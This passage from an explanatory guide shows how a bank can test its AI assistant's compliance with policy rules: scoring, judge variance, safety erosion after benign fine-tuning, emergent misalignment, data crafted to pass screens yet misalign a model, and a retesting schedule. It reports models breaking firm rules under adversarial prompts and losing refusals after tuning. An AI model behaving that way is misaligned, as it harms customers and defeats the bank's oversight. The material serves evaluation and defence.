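For each one, a model wrote four test messages: a direct request, a request inside a scenario, a borderline case and an adversarial one. A judge scored each answer 0 if it complied, 0.5 if it was marginal and 1 if it broke the rule. With $\bar v_i$ as the average for rule $i$, the compliance score is

$$1-\frac{\sum_i w_i\bar v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weight $w_i$ is 5 for rules with words such as "must" and 1.5 for those with "should". Suppose the bank's assistant gives a wrong penalty in one of four tests of a "must" rule and breaks a "should" rule about tone in two of four tests. Its score is $1-(5\times0.25+1.5\times0.5)/6.5=0.69$. If it had declined to discuss the penalty instead of getting it wrong, that test would not be counted and the score would rise to 0.88. Rhodes and Singer report refusals separately for this reason.

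They also subtract the score on adversarial requests from the score on direct ones. GPT-4o scored 0.213 lower on adversarial requests, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no drop. GPT-4o broke 70.7% of the firm rules in OpenAI's own Model Spec at least once. This measure is strict because one failure in four tests counts as breaking a rule. GPT-4o failed 36.2% of individual test messages, compared with about 19% for the two Claude models on the same document. The GPT-4o version was also sixteen months older than the document. The newer GPT-5.5 did better, but it still broke more of the firm rules than the Claude models on a matched set of tests.

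Rescoring stored answers with two other judges hardly changed the ranking of the models but changed individual scores a lot. For one model, the three judges' scores differed by up to 0.216. A requirement to "score at least 0.9" therefore means little unless the judge is specified.

Only 25.4% of the obligations in conduct regulation passed the vote, because most of them bind the firm and a single answer can't meet or violate them. The bank's lawyers would first have to translate such duties into rules for the assistant. Extraction also tended to drop exceptions, which makes models look less compliant than they are. But the record-keeping is worth copying for tests based on any document. Rhodes and Singer froze the test messages, fixed the version of the judge and stored every answer, so anyone can rescore an old test without running the model again.

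### What later training can undo

Suppose the bank's assistant passes its tests, and six months later another team tunes it on 3,000 letters to improve its summaries. Even if none of the letters mentions investments, the assistant may become worse at declining to recommend a fund.

Researchers have seen this repeatedly with general safety rules. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) studies how refusals erode when the new data contain neither harmful content nor examples of refusing. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), tuning two models on school mathematics with ordinary LoRA substantially weakened their safety, though less than tuning on harmful data did. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 138 tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters. Only some kinds of tuning weakened refusals. In those cases, a simple classifier could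 still tell from the models' internal states which requests were harmful, so the models had apparently kept the distinction but stopped acting on it.

That is fairly encouraging, because restoring a link should take less data than teaching the distinction again, and *When Safety Routing Breaks* also argues that the lost behaviour is recoverable. Nobody has shown that a bank's investment rule erodes in the same way. The rule may be more fragile, since the model learned it from a few thousand examples rather than from a large developer's whole training run.

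The bank has several ways to limit the damage:

- Mix the policy examples, with their permitted twins, into every later training set.
- Use few passes and, where possible, the model's own correct answers, which cause less forgetting.
- Keep the summarizing skill in a separate LoRA addition and load it only for that task.
- Keep the rules in the system prompt and the filter on answers, since later tuning of the assistant doesn't change either.

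Special training methods can help too, though they can weaken the model's performance on other tasks. The method in *RefusalGuard* limits how far tuning can alter the model's internal handling of refusals, and it preserved safety much better than ordinary LoRA. But in a test with harmful tuning data, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 63.5% on school mathematics with this method and 72.5% without it.

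Long reinforcement learning is less well understood. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements that its AI agents found in August would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A good test result before an update doesn't show how the model will behave afterward either. Two models can give the same answers to every test question and still have different weights, so the same further training may change them differently. Bakman and colleagues write in the subtitle of *Hair-trigger alignment* (2026), which is cited in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), that black-box evaluation "cannot guarantee post-update alignment".

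### Why screening the data is not enough

Screening new training data takes less work than retesting the model and catches obvious problems, such as an answer that recommends a fund, but it can't show that the data are safe.

In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites evidence that general misbehaviour is a more stable solution for the model to learn than misbehaviour confined to one task. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers have also produced the effect with harmless or unrelated data.

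So data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model. Somebody could deliberately write such data by trying many versions against a screen and keeping the ones that pass. This risk matters most to a bank that buys or downloads examples.

The bank should therefore add questions unrelated to banking to its test. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* recommends comparing the result with a matched control, a copy of the model tuned on harmless data of the same kind. If both copies get worse, the tuning process is the likely cause. If only the bank's copy does, the bank should suspect the new examples. The test should also measure abilities, because a confused answer can look malicious.

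### When to test again

How much the bank has to retest depends on what changed:

| Change | What to run |
|---|---|
| A published penalty or rate | Program check that answers give the new figure |
| Wording of the system prompt, or the search software | All policy sets, including borderline requests |
| A rule in the policy | New requests and labels for that rule, then all policy sets |
| Any further tuning, however harmless the data | The full test, with unrelated questions and general abilities |
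| A new model from the vendor | The full test on the new model, first with the prompt alone and then after tuning |
| The judge | Rescore stored answers with both judges and estimate $s$ and $f$ again |
| Nothing known | The frozen policy sets every three months, and a sample of real conversations every month |

A vendor's new model may pass the tests with the prompt alone, in which case the bank can stop tuning. If the model is hosted, the bank should ask for a dated version that the supplier won't change without notice.

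For the monthly sample, staff could read 300 real answers to questions about investments and investigate if five or more break the rule. If the true rate is still 0.5%, this raises a false alarm about 2% of the time. If the rate has risen to 3%, it catches the change about 95% of the time. The failures make good training examples, but the bank has to remove any request it trains on from the test and should replace it with a new one of the same kind.
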